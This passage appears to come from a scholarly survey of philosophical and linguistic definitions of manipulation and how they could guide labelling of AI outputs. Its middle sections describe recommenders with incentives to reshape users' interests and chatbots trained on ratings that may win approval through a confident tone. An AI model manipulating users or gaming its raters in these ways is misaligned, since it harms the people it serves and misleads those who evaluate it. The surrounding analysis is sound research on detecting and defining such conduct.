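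Kate Manne weakens the condition further by allowing the intention to be unconscious. Her character Joan sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan does not consciously want to make them feel guilty, but Manne judges that Joan is manipulating them.

Michael Klenk shifts attention from what manipulators intend to what they fail to care about. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that manipulators choose a method because it works and are careless about whether it reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to act on good reasons because she recognises them. It need not be a dry argument, since a picture or a display of emotion can also help someone see why something matters. Klenk states the account as two conditions, and an influencer who violates either of them is manipulating:

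1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer had chosen a method, that method would have revealed reasons to the target.

The first condition explains why Gorin's candidate Green, who hid her climate plans, counts as a manipulator. She would presumably have used bad arguments if they had won just as many votes. The condition also covers a school cafeteria manager who puts the salad where pupils are most likely to pick it up. He wants them to eat well, but he chose the arrangement because it works, and they learn nothing about food from it. A marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits need not count as a manipulator, even if he doesn't care what happens to the people who read it, because Klenk's account concerns the means of influence and not its outcome.

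Klenk adds the second condition to handle an unusual case in which the only way to influence Mr Spock is to send him written proofs. Every available method then reveals reasons, so nobody could violate the first condition, although it seems that someone could still use him for bad ends. But every proof would also satisfy the second condition, so adding that condition does not seem to solve the problem.

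The carelessness definition also covers some behaviour that few people would call manipulative. Klenk rejects a broader definition partly because it would include dressing up for a job interview, but his own seems to include it too, since an applicant usually chooses her suit for its effect. Klenk could reply that the suit shows she takes the interview seriously. Or he could call her manipulative but deny that she does anything wrong, since he thinks lovers and parents of small children often manipulate permissibly. The second reply is consistent, but a labeller who followed it would mark a lot of harmless behaviour as manipulative.

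### Systems that may have no intentions

Klenk's account is attractive for AI because it applies whether or not a machine can intend anything. Suppose a shop uses software that shows visitors two versions of a page and automatically keeps the one that sells more. The winning version may hide the "no thanks" button, even though the owner never looked at it and did not want to trick anyone. Klenk's account counts this as manipulation because the owner does not care how the page persuades customers, while an account that requires intended trickery would not.

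He also thinks a system can itself function manipulatively. The function of a "watch next video" prompt, for example, might be to keep people watching. If its function is not to reveal reasons to them, the prompt counts as manipulation even though the software has no thoughts about anybody.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues reach a related view in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk. In their example, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a groundless fear, but it does not manipulate her. They argue that an influence is manipulative only if the behaviour or feature behind it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. The fact that cracks frighten people played no part in making the mud look like one, whereas an advertising algorithm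 shows a particular advertisement because people like this user are likely to click on it.

This condition excludes accidents, but it cannot identify manipulation by itself. A good teacher who repeats an explanation because it tends to help pupils understand also meets it, but isn't manipulating them. Pepp and colleagues therefore suggest combining the condition with an account of what manipulative influence does to people, such as Barnhill's. They also think their approach suits regulation, because a regulator can more easily study an influence and what sustains it than judge someone's inner state.

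Carelessness is harder to apply to a particular message. Klenk gives the example of a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." He suggests comparing this message with what the system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. It might have mentioned the salt in the meal and the user's blood pressure. A difference between the two messages would be a sign of indifference. But somebody has to write the comparison message, and two conscientious advisers could write very different ones. Klenk also recognises that all generative AI might be manipulative on his account, in which case the label would not separate honest answers from dishonest ones.

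Klenk doubts that wording alone can show whether a message is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation about a borrowed book. A program that classifies text would also need information about how the message came about, and Klenk thinks researchers have not yet identified all the relevant facts.

### Harm and the choice of baseline

Some manipulation benefits its target, or at least does no harm. The cafeteria manager's pupils, for example, eat more salad. Allen Wood describes a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of having security remove him, and many people would praise the politician for it. Jongepier and Klenk add that harm cannot distinguish manipulation from coercion, which also usually leaves people worse off. People can also end up with the wrong product or the wrong candidate without anyone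 having manipulated them.

The harm condition would not help a labeller decide any case if overriding people's judgement counted as harm. A defender of the condition could say this to explain why even helpful manipulation is harmful, but the labeller would then find harm wherever he found manipulation.

Anyone who wants to prevent the worst manipulation still needs a definition of harm. Carroll and colleagues cite one from Richens and colleagues, in which an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the action. Suppose Lena rates her well-being at 6 out of 10 when she joins a social network, and at 5 after a year of seeing posts that its recommender picks for her. The table gives three invented baselines.

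| What Lena's 5 is compared with | Her well-being | Did the recommender harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| Her state when she joined | 6 | Yes |
| A year on the same network with the newest posts first | 4 | No |
| A year without the network | 7 | Yes |

The first baseline is the easiest to measure, but it assumes that any decline is the recommender's fault. Researchers who treat every significant change from a person's initial state as harmful face a similar problem. People change anyway, and some changes are good for them, as when a news feed corrects an outdated belief. The other baselines require estimating how Lena's year would have gone otherwise. Even with excellent data, someone would have to decide whether "without the recommender" means the newest posts first, a random selection, a competitor's recommender or no network at all.

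Carroll and some of his colleagues have tried to estimate how people's preferences would shift without a recommender. They acknowledge that this conceals a value judgement, since people might become more polarised anyway, and a system that left this drift alone would then appear harmless. Farquhar and colleagues propose specifying a "delicate state", the parts of a person that a system should have no incentive to change, such as moods or beliefs. Designers must still decide which parts to include.

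Other researchers leave harm out and treat all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses maths exercises to improve a student's understanding would then count as manipulative, even if the student had asked for this help.

### Incentives and causal influence diagrams

The remaining axis is incentives. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, structure nodes represent important facts about its environment, and utility nodes represent what its training rewards.

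Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over a variable, such as a person's interests, if a path runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to the system's reward.

Suppose a site recommends videos to Omar, who likes cooking and has a slight interest in political quarrels. An angry political video gets fewer clicks from him tonight than a cooking video would, but it leaves him wanting more videos like it tomorrow.

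| Tonight's recommendation | Clicks tonight | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Angry political video | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The diagram for this example contains two paths:

- tonight's video → tonight's clicks
- tonight's video → Omar's interests tomorrow → tomorrow's clicks

If training rewards only tonight's clicks, the second path does not end in a reward, so the system has no incentive to change Omar's interests and does best by recommending the cooking video. Rewarding the total puts a reward at the end of that path. This gives the system an instrumental control incentive over his interests, and recommending the political video earns a higher reward.

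The result depends on which nodes the researcher includes in the diagram. A video's title might make Omar angry within seconds, leading him to click. If the diagram includes his mood tonight, even a system that optimizes only for tonight's clicks has an incentive to affect it. Carroll and colleagues admit that the right nodes are often unclear, and that a person's beliefs and preferences may not separate neatly. An AI system may also represent the world in categories that people do not use.

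Removing a system's incentive to manipulate people can make manipulation less likely, even without an exact definition of manipulation. Designers could restrict what the system can do, or change its reward to penalize influencing people. They could also train it on a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its recommendations have no effect on Omar's interests.

To draw the diagram, a researcher needs to know how the company trained the system, including what data it used. Knowing the reward is not enough, because a language model trained to imitate internet text may copy manipulative writing without any reward for manipulating people. Outside researchers rarely get this information about recommenders, because companies want to stop people from gaming their systems and a public demonstration of manipulation could damage their reputation.

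Even with full access, an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An untrained system that produces random outputs has a very small chance of manipulating someone. A trained system may have an incentive that it never acts on, perhaps because it had too little data to discover that angry videos increase its reward. The maths program also has an incentive without manipulating the student, since its exercises affect its reward by changing what the student knows.

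### Formal tests of intent

Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from systems that influence people by chance. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They do not claim that the system has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible for its safety.

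Two more precise definitions give conditions that a researcher could try to check. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no alternative with a higher expected utility according to its own world model and utility function. If the site's system correctly predicts the clicks in the table and its utility function is their total, then by this definition it intends to recommend the political video.

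Ashton's most basic definition, inspired by criminal law, concerns results. A system intends a result through an action if:

1. it had alternative actions;
2. it can observe when the result occurs;
3. it foresees that the action will cause the result;
4. the result benefits it.

The second condition could matter a great deal in Omar's case. A system that records only clicks can observe whether he clicks more tomorrow, so it may intend that he does. It can observe his growing taste for quarrels only if his clicks count as a way of observing his interests. If they do not, then on this definition the system does not intend to change his interests, even though it benefits from the change.

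Both definitions refer to what the system values and predicts, which language models and many other systems do not store in a form that people can read. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, may eventually recover some of this information. Kenton and colleagues offer another approach. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A researcher could retrain the system on simulated users who lose interest after an angry video. If it then stopped recommending such videos, that would suggest it had recommended them because of their effect on clicks. This comes close to the explanation that Pepp and colleagues require, but the researcher must be able to change the system's environment and retrain it.

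Carroll and colleagues find it hard to include intent in a definition of manipulation because researchers do not agree on how to measure it or how much of it should be enough. They also find it risky to leave intent out, because the definition would then include accidents. For example, systems often explore unusual actions during training, and one of these might covertly harm a person and earn a reward even though the system does not take that action consistently.

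### Language models

In an early definition for language agents, Kenton and colleagues (2021) avoided the question of intent. They required that the person's response benefit the agent, and that the influence bypass the person's rational deliberation, produce a faulty mental state or pressure the person with the threat of repercussions. They chose a broad definition for safety, but admitted that it may be too broad because it could include a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

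Klenk objects that a single label for such different things gives designers little guidance. For example, a disclaimer may expose a hidden influence without relieving any pressure. A codebook could reduce this problem by having annotators record which of the three features they found. They would still have to judge whether the person's response benefited the agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest judging this from the agent's objective function, the formula for what its training rewards, but an annotator reading a conversation usually cannot see it.

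Developers often train chatbots by asking people to rate answers and rewarding the model for answers that people are likely to approve of. Carroll and colleagues argue that this probably gives a model an incentive to win approval by any available means. For example, an authoritative tone might persuade raters to approve a wrong answer. But in 2023 they described work on measuring the incentives and intentions of language models as preliminary, and knew of nobody who had applied causal influence diagrams to language models. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by writing a hidden goal into a model's instructions, and so know what the model is supposed to pursue. An annotator reading an ordinary transcript doesn't know this. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer with great confidence, the annotator cannot tell from the text whether training rewarded the confident tone or the model picked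 it up from the writing it learned to imitate.

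## Is manipulation the exploitation of mental shortcuts?

To find an intention or a lack of care, a labeller has to consider whoever produced the message. The linguists Didier Maillat and Steve Oswald start instead with the person who hears it. In *Defining Manipulative Discourse* (2009), they argue that people take shortcuts to understand language, and that a manipulator uses these shortcuts to keep them from noticing whatever would expose the message.

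Maillat and Oswald focused on the hearer because they doubted that falsehood, harm or the speaker's social power could identify every case of manipulation. In one of their examples, a man is seriously ill and terrified of needles. His friend hears that the local hospital has a new treatment, given by injection, which eases the pain and sometimes cures the disease. The friend gets him to go there without telling him what the treatment involves. Although both men want him to recover, Maillat and Oswald call this manipulation because of how he came to his decision, which he made without thinking of needles.

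### How a hearer chooses a context

The account relies on relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed to explain how people understand each other. Words alone rarely settle what a speaker means, so hearers have to add background assumptions. In an example from Oswald, Maillat and de Saussure's *Deceptive and uncooperative verbal communication*, someone asks where Brian is and is told that his car is in front of his house. The hearer adds the assumption that people are usually at home when their car is there, and concludes that Brian is at home.

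In this theory, a context is the set of assumptions that a hearer uses to interpret an utterance. An assumption is more relevant the more it does for the hearer's beliefs, by adding to them, strengthening them or correcting them, and the less effort it takes to bring to mind. Hearers build a context step by step:

1. They start with the assumptions that come most easily, such as what they can see and what someone has just said.
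2. They interpret the utterance with these assumptions.
3. If the result is not worth the effort, they add assumptions that are harder to reach and try again.
4. They stop at the first interpretation that is relevant enough.

Stopping early saves time but also allows mistakes. Suppose the person asking about Brian knows that he walks to work on Fridays, and today is Friday. "He's at home" already answers her question, so she may never think about what day it is, even though nobody has misled her. Sperber and two colleagues call people "cognitive optimists" because people trust their quick conclusions and rarely check them.

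### The two steps of manipulation

According to Maillat and Oswald, a manipulator influences when the hearer stops looking for an interpretation. The manipulator first makes a convenient set of assumptions so prominent that the hearer will almost inevitably use it to interpret the message that matters, which they call the target utterance. The manipulator also keeps the hearer from reaching a wider set of assumptions that would make the message look doubtful. One move can do both, because a hearer who is satisfied with an interpretation stops looking for another. In *Constraining context*, they write that a speaker can make an assumption prominent by making it easier to bring to mind or by making it seem more certain, for example by having an expert vouch for it.

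Their main example is the American government's case for invading Iraq in 2003, with "We must wage war against Iraq" as the target utterance. In the first step, they argue, the government linked Iraq to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Memories of the attacks were vivid and frightening, so they came to mind with little effort. A hearer who interprets the target utterance with these memories in mind sees the war as self-defence against people who have already struck.

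In the second step, this hearer does not consider a wider context, in which Iraq had no part in the attacks and the call for war would need some other justification. A hearer who already finds the call relevant has little reason to look further. As evidence that the government was deliberately steering people, Maillat and Oswald cite President Bush's speech of January 2003, in which he said that Saddam Hussein had recently sought uranium from Africa. Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, had investigated a report that Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger and had dismissed it as dubious.

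The example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it. Maillat and Oswald report that about half of Americans connected Saddam with the attacks by the time the invasion began, and they treat this as a sign that the strategy worked. But a single survey cannot show where people got the belief, and many may have suspected him before any official mentioned Iraq. The uranium claim was also about weapons, not about who carried out the attacks.

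Because the account describes what happens to the hearer, it can include people who manipulate without knowing it. When a cult follower sincerely repeats the leader's creed, her listeners end up with the same narrow set of assumptions as if the leader had spoken, and Maillat and Oswald say that she can manipulate them unknowingly. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that manipulation involves a deliberate intention to deceive. They suggest that the follower may be passing on the leader's intention along with his words. That could cover a slogan that someone designed to mislead, but not an honest mistake that spreads from person to person.

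### What experiments on shortcuts have found

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer but sometimes misleads. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in the 1970s with studies of how people judge probability. They found, for example, that people estimate how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. Someone who hears about a shy, tidy man may guess that he is a librarian, forgetting how few librarians there are. Psychologists call predictable errors of this kind, whether in judgement, reasoning or memory, "cognitive illusions", by analogy with optical illusions.

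Maillat and Oswald rely most on the Moses illusion. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Around two thirds answered "two", although in the Bible Noah built the Ark. People noticed the error more often when the researchers replaced Moses with Richard Nixon, who fits the story much less well. Other researchers have found similar errors, and in one experiment readers missed anomalies in a short text even after being warned about them.

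Maillat and Oswald's explanation is that people are busy answering the question, so they take "Moses" to mean roughly "a figure from the Bible" and don't consider the name further. The illusion supports their claim that hearers can overlook something they know. But some people in these experiments said afterwards that they had noticed the mistake and answered anyway, so an answer of "two" does not always mean that someone missed it. The question also does not persuade anyone to do anything.

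Repetition comes closer to persuasion. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) gave college students 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, on three occasions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. The students rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each statement was true. Their average rating for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings for new statements hardly changed. A meta-analysis of 51 studies by Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) confirmed that repetition makes statements seem truer. Maillat and Oswald use the effect to explain why advertisers repeat themselves and why "everybody says so" is convincing even when it is a poor argument. But half a point is a modest increase, and most of these studies used trivia that people had little reason to care about.

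The halo effect is the tendency to let one good quality, such as beauty, improve one's opinion of a person's other qualities. *The Argument and the Honey Pot* applies it to seduction, arguing that attractive speakers seem more competent, which makes their arguments seem stronger. David Landy and Harold Sigall (1974) tested a similar effect by asking 60 male students to grade either a good essay or a poor one. Some saw a photograph of an attractive woman who had supposedly written it, some saw an unattractive woman, and some saw no photograph. The table gives the average grades on a nine-point scale.

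| | Attractive author | No photograph | Unattractive author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good essay | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poor essay | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

An attractive photograph raised grades only a little compared with no photograph. Most of the difference between the attractive and unattractive authors came from the low grades that the men gave the unattractive one, especially for the poor essay. When Robert Kaplan (1978) ran a similar experiment with judges of both sexes, men again favoured the attractive woman's essay but women did not. The evidence that beauty affects how people judge an argument is therefore weaker than the evidence that it affects how they judge a person, which is good. Carlota Batres and Victor Shiramizu (2022) analysed ratings of faces from 45 countries and found in every world region that people rated attractive faces as more intelligent and trustworthy.

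None of these experiments tests whether manipulators work in the two steps. According to Oswald and colleagues, researchers would have to compare a neutral wording with one that makes certain assumptions more prominent, or others less so, and show that the change makes hearers understand the message less well. For instance, they could remind half of a group about a recent terrorist attack before everyone reads the same call for war, then ask each person to list objections. If the reminded readers thought of fewer objections, the account would gain some direct support.

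### Does the account cover nearly all speech?

Honest speakers also influence what comes to mind first. A doctor who wants a patient to finish a course of antibiotics talks about the infection before mentioning an upset stomach. A teacher explains a rule with one clear example and leaves the exceptions for later. Both narrow the context in which people understand them, and they would be very hard to follow if they didn't. Oswald, in *Rhetoric and cognition*, uses the same selection of information to explain why rhetoric in general is effective. If manipulation were just the narrowing of context, almost every competent speaker would be a manipulator.

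The subtitle of *Constraining context selection* (Maillat, 2013) refers to "the pragmatic inevitability of manipulation". It is plausible that hearers will always be open to manipulation, because they have to stop interpreting at some point and other people can influence where they stop. It doesn't follow that every speaker takes advantage of this. *Biases and constraints in communication* (Maillat and Oswald, 2013) reports that Maillat defines persuasion and manipulation separately, and that he describes manipulation as an attempt to actively prevent hearers from reaching certain assumptions.

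Actively preventing a thought is hard to tell apart from failing to prompt it. The teacher knows that her pupils will probably stop at the clear example and not think of exceptions. The account needs a further condition to avoid labelling her a manipulator.

Oswald, in *It Is Easy to Miss Something You Are Not Looking For*, supplies one by requiring a hidden goal. What he now calls deception is much the same as what he and Maillat earlier called manipulation. In his definition, an utterance is deceptive if the speaker intentionally uses it to pursue a goal covertly. Someone who narrows the context without a hidden goal may be influencing people, or even arguing badly, but is not deceiving them. The teacher is therefore not deceiving her pupils, because they know that she wants them to learn the rule.

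The condition also covers some innocent behaviour. A woman who asks her husband to pick up a parcel across town, so that his friends can prepare a surprise party, is pursuing a hidden goal. Yet it excludes the cult follower, whom Maillat and Oswald wanted to include. For labelling, its main drawback is that it again requires evidence of the speaker's intention, which the account had seemed to make unnecessary. Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that proving an intention to mislead is "out of reach for discourse analysis".

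Another condition, from Oswald, is that the deceived hearer was kept from thinking of critical information, meaning information that would have led them to question the message. It could be a contradiction within the message, a conflict with the hearer's own beliefs or values, a fact that undermines what the speaker said, or a reason to doubt the speaker's goodwill or competence. Oswald also requires that this information exists and that the hearer could have accessed it.

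On this test, the sick man's friend manipulates him, because the man would have questioned the plan if he had thought of needles. The doctor may not be manipulating the patient, if the patient would have taken the antibiotics anyway. But many honest messages also count as manipulation on this test. Someone who praises a restaurant to a friend and forgets to mention the slow service has left out a fact that could have changed the friend's mind. Oswald's proviso about access creates another difficulty. If a company destroys the only report of a product's defects, its customers can no longer find out about them, so the proviso, read strictly, would excuse the company.

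### When shortcuts serve people well

Research on heuristics suggests a narrower condition. Oswald and colleagues, citing the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, say that mental shortcuts, or heuristics, give people reasonably reliable knowledge for a fraction of the effort of a full evaluation. In a well-known example, Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the American students correctly chose San Diego, but all of the German students did. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and picked the city whose name they recognised. This works because big cities are mentioned more often than small ones.

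If relying on a shortcut is often sensible, then inviting someone to rely on one is often harmless. A pharmacist who says "Most people take this with food" is appealing to what others do, and her customer can reasonably follow that advice without asking for the underlying studies. Manipulation could instead be defined as getting people to use a shortcut where it gives the wrong answer, particularly when the speaker has arranged for it to mislead them.

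Maillat and Oswald describe a case that fits this version well. In 2008, journalists reported that the Pentagon had been briefing retired officers on how to assess events in wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan. These officers appeared on American television as independent military analysts. Viewers who trusted them were using a good shortcut, since independent experts usually know more than the audience does. The Pentagon made this shortcut unreliable by influencing the analysts without telling viewers.

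This condition improves on the general account because it classes the Pentagon's conduct as manipulation but not the pharmacist's. It still misses some clear cases. Gorin's would-be liar gives you only sound advice for two months, so your shortcut of trusting people who have been right before works throughout. Cases of pressure are a bigger problem, because neither Tonya nor the parent who buys the phone has to misjudge anything by relying on a shortcut. Maillat and Oswald could say that the prospect of a quiet evening crowds out the parent's other thoughts, but a parent can give in while thinking about the cost.

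### Sunstein and reflective choice

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Cass Sunstein, who helped introduce the term "nudge", defines an effort to influence someone as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to the person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This is close to the view that manipulation bypasses reason, but it makes manipulation a matter of degree. An advertisement that mixes useful facts with cheerful music might be slightly manipulative, and one that has only the music might be more so.

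The definition does not require a bias or an error, so it covers some kinds of pressure that the shortcut account misses. A teenager who asks for the ninth time is trying to wear his parent down, and gives the parent nothing new to reflect on. Emotional blackmail fits less well, because Irving's threat can make Tonya deliberate carefully about what his friendship is worth.

What Sunstein's definition covers depends on the word "sufficiently", which he deliberately leaves open. Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a burning theatre does not invite the audience to deliberate, and should not. Sufficient reflection could mean very little in an emergency and a lot when choosing a mortgage. Annotators would then have to judge how much reflection each decision deserves, and sensible people could disagree about a decision as ordinary as buying a coat.

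People can also reflect at length and still be misled. An American in 2003 might have spent weeks weighing the case for war while taking for granted that Iraq had helped to plan the September 11 attacks. The government's campaign appealed to this person's capacity for deliberation but also supplied a false premise. Maillat and Oswald's account explains such a case better than Sunstein's because it covers which assumptions people reason from as well as how much they reason.

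### What a labeller can mark

The shortcut account may suit labelling because many of the devices it explains appear in the text. Oswald lists several that discourse analysts have studied for decades. A writer can use the passive voice to leave out who did something, choose a metaphor that makes a claim seem more certain, or word a sentence so that readers take a doubtful claim for granted. Oswald and colleagues add euphemisms and faulty arguments such as false dilemmas. Codebooks for AI outputs sometimes use similar lists of cues. With clear definitions and examples, annotators could probably learn to spot most of these devices.

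Finding a device does not show that it misleads anyone. The table compares ordinary and potentially misleading uses of four devices.

| Device | Ordinary use | Use that may mislead | What a labeller would need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive that omits who acted | "Two hikers were found alive" | "Eleven Africans were shot dead", when the police shot them | Who acted, and whether readers already knew |
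| Appeal to an expert | A forecaster's storm warning | An "independent" analyst whom the Pentagon has briefed | Whether the expert is independent and well informed |
| Appeal to popularity | "Most people take this with food" | "Everybody says so", about a rumour | Whether people agree, and what they base it on |
| Euphemism | "He passed away" | "Collateral damage" | Whether readers realise that people died |

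A faulty argument does not prove bad faith either. After the September 11 attacks, Bush told Congress, "Either you are with us, or you are with the terrorists." This is a false dilemma, since a country could oppose both. An annotator could mark it as one from the text alone. But Oswald and colleagues point out that Bush may have believed there were only two sides, or simply reasoned badly. Oswald himself says that the approach "does not take us very far in identifying deception in discourse". Once an analyst has other grounds for thinking deception took place, he offers the approach mainly to explain how it succeeded.

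The audience's reaction is just as hard to infer from the words. In a French presidential debate in 2012, François Hollande said that Nicolas Sarkozy was always happy with himself. When Sarkozy called this a lie, Hollande replied ironically that Sarkozy must then be very unhappy with himself. Oswald finds three fallacies in the reply and suggests that viewers were too busy enjoying the joke to examine the argument. That may be right, but viewers may also have seen what Hollande was doing and admired his timing, and a transcript can't be used to tell which happened.

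Audiences can also respond differently to the same device. Oswald and colleagues cite research by Jos Hornikx and others suggesting that an appeal to authority which works on Dutch readers may not work on German ones. A label for whether a message exploited a shortcut would therefore have to specify whose shortcut it was. Labelling only the presence of the device avoids this problem, but the label should then be "appeal to authority" rather than "manipulation".

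Some messages contain no device for an annotator to mark. On 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to a British government minister, sent colleagues an email suggesting that it was a good day to bury bad news. She had in mind an awkward announcement about councillors' expenses. Such an announcement could be true, complete and clearly worded, and still escape notice because people were thinking about the attacks. Maillat and Oswald consider this manipulation. An annotator who saw only the announcement would find nothing wrong with it. The date would be a reason for suspicion, but the evidence of intent was in Moore's email.

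## Is manipulation an abuse of power or of a social role?

Jo Moore's suggestion was useful to her colleagues because the government they worked for decided when to publish the news about expenses. Someone with no say over the timing could not have acted on the same idea. Some theorists think a position like this is part of what makes an influence manipulative. They ask who is speaking to whom, and what power or duties the speaker has.

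### Van Dijk's account

The linguist Teun van Dijk gives an account of this kind in *Discurso y manipulación* (2006). He works in critical discourse analysis, which studies how people use language to gain, keep and abuse power. He says manipulation happens in society, in the mind and in language, and argues that a theory has to cover all three.

Van Dijk treats manipulation in society as a form of dominance, by which he means the abuse of power. Manipulators use speech, writing or images to make people believe or do things that benefit the manipulators and harm the people themselves. This confirms the inequality that made the manipulation possible. Van Dijk limits his account to speakers who act as members of a dominant group or a powerful institution. To influence many people, they also need access to public discourse, such as parliamentary debates, news, textbooks and television. He calls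 the politicians, journalists, academics and others who have this access "symbolic elites". Their access depends on their power and helps them keep that power.

The audience must also be in a weak position. Van Dijk lists four things that can make people unable to detect or resist manipulation:

- They lack the knowledge to argue against false, incomplete or biased claims.
- They hold basic values or ideologies that they cannot easily deny or ignore.
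- They have strong emotions or a trauma that makes them vulnerable.
- Their social position inclines them to accept what elite people or organisations tell them.

Not everyone in the audience has to fit this description. Sceptics do little to hinder a manipulator unless they control the main media.

Manipulation interferes with how people understand a message and what they remember of it. A newspaper can draw attention to a trivial detail by putting it in the headline, and a lawyer can hide an unwelcome clause in long sentences full of rare words. The effects last longer when manipulation changes what van Dijk calls mental models, which are people's own representations of events, including their opinions and feelings. His example is the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. José María Aznar's Spanish government tried to convince the press and the public that the Basque group ETA was responsible,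 which would have suited its policies against ETA. It soon became clear that al-Qaeda had carried out the attack. According to van Dijk, voters felt manipulated and removed Aznar's party from office.

Manipulators gain most when people generalise from one event to an attitude that a whole group shares. Van Dijk argues that after 11 September 2001 the American government turned fear of one attack into lasting support for military spending and limits on civil rights. Once people hold such an attitude, a government hardly needs to manipulate them again to get their agreement.

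Manipulators use language to stress their own side's good deeds and the other side's bad ones, and to play down their own side's bad deeds and the other side's good ones. They can do this through the choice of topic, the amount of detail, metaphors, the passive voice or the size of the type. A general might say that "our forces neutralised a threat" but "their thugs murdered civilians", although both phrases describe killings.

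The linguist Paul Chilton has asked whether any manipulative persuasion is intrinsically verbal. On van Dijk's account the answer is probably no, because he doubts that any device occurs only in manipulation and thinks the same words can be manipulative in one situation and harmless in another. He also concedes that manipulation uses ordinary mental processes, which explain how it works but not why it is illegitimate. The account of mental shortcuts had the same difficulty, since honest speakers can trigger those shortcuts too.

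### Where legitimate persuasion ends

Van Dijk distinguishes manipulation from legitimate persuasion by how free the audience is. In legitimate persuasion, people can believe or act as they please, depending on whether they accept the arguments. In manipulation they are more passive and are victims, typically because they cannot see the speaker's real intentions or the full consequences of what the speaker wants. He gives the example of governments and media that lead citizens to blame unemployment on immigrants rather than government policy.

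Van Dijk rejects several simpler tests of when manipulation is illegitimate. A rule that speakers must always state their aims would be too strict, because hearers usually work these out from the situation. A rule against serving one's own interests would exclude almost all speech, including ordinary requests. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, speakers should be truthful, relevant and suitably complete, but people often break these maxims, sometimes for good reasons. Van Dijk instead argues that manipulation is illegitimate because it violates the rights of the people it targets and favours powerful groups at the expense of weaker ones. He leaves a fuller justification to the ethics of discourse.

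These two grounds can give different results. Suppose a health ministry exaggerates the danger of an infection, which leads many people to get a vaccine that is good for them. The ministry has violated their right to accurate information but served their interests. Van Dijk defines a practice as illegitimate if it favours only one party's interests and harms those of the recipients, so the campaign is not manipulation by that definition, though it is by his appeal to rights. Such cases are common, since officials who mislead the public often believe they are doing it for the public's good.

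### Blair's speech on Iraq

On 18 March 2003, British prime minister Tony Blair asked the House of Commons to support the invasion of Iraq. Van Dijk analyses two passages from early in the speech.

Blair begins by saying that it is right for the House to debate the issue and pass judgement, and that he does not disrespect opposing views. Van Dijk sees this as positive self-presentation that shows Blair as a good democrat. He also considers it misleading, because he believes the government had already decided the year before. Blair then offers a choice between standing British troops down and holding firm. In van Dijk's reading, this makes Blair look steadfast and makes a vote against the war look disloyal to the troops. Blair's contrast between democracies and dictatorship implies that opponents of the war are helping Saddam Hussein. Blair also stresses how passionately he believes in his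 course and mocks the Liberal Democrats, who opposed it, as opportunists.

In the second passage, Blair says the issue matters so much because it will determine how Britain and the world confront "the central security threat of the 21st century", and the pattern of international politics for the next generation. Van Dijk finds exaggeration here, and an idea of "us" that expands from Britain to include Europe, the United States and the rest of the free world.

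Van Dijk acknowledges that legitimate parliamentary speeches use many of the same moves, so he also has to show that the members of Parliament were in a weak position. They did not have the secret intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Labour members could not defeat the motion without endangering their own government, and few were willing to risk their careers. A vote against the war could harm relations with the United States, look like a betrayal of the troops and expose a member to accusations of defending Saddam.

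Of these reasons, only the missing intelligence concerns something members did not know. The others are political pressures that they understood well. Van Dijk says that they were not stupid, and that few could refuse Blair even though they knew he was manipulating them. This fits poorly with his description of manipulation as something people typically fail to see through. Counting such pressure as manipulation also makes the account very broad, because any prime minister who stakes the government's survival on a vote puts similar pressure on members. Some members did refuse Blair, and the next day's *New York Times* reported that he had survived "a mutiny".

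Members' lack of access to intelligence is a better reason. In a later article, *Discurso, conocimiento, poder y política*, van Dijk (2010) studies how Blair manages knowledge in the same speech. Speakers leave most of what they know unsaid, and they decide what to assert and what to take for granted by judging what their hearers already know. A prime minister has an unusual advantage in this. When Blair says of Iraq's denials that "no serious intelligence service anywhere in the world believes them", an ordinary member has no way to check the claim.

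The analysis also depends on van Dijk's view of the war. He thinks one of its real aims was control of a major oil-producing country, and that the weapons were an excuse. A reader who thought the invasion would make Britain safer could accept everything he says about Blair's wording and still deny that Blair acted against anyone's interests.

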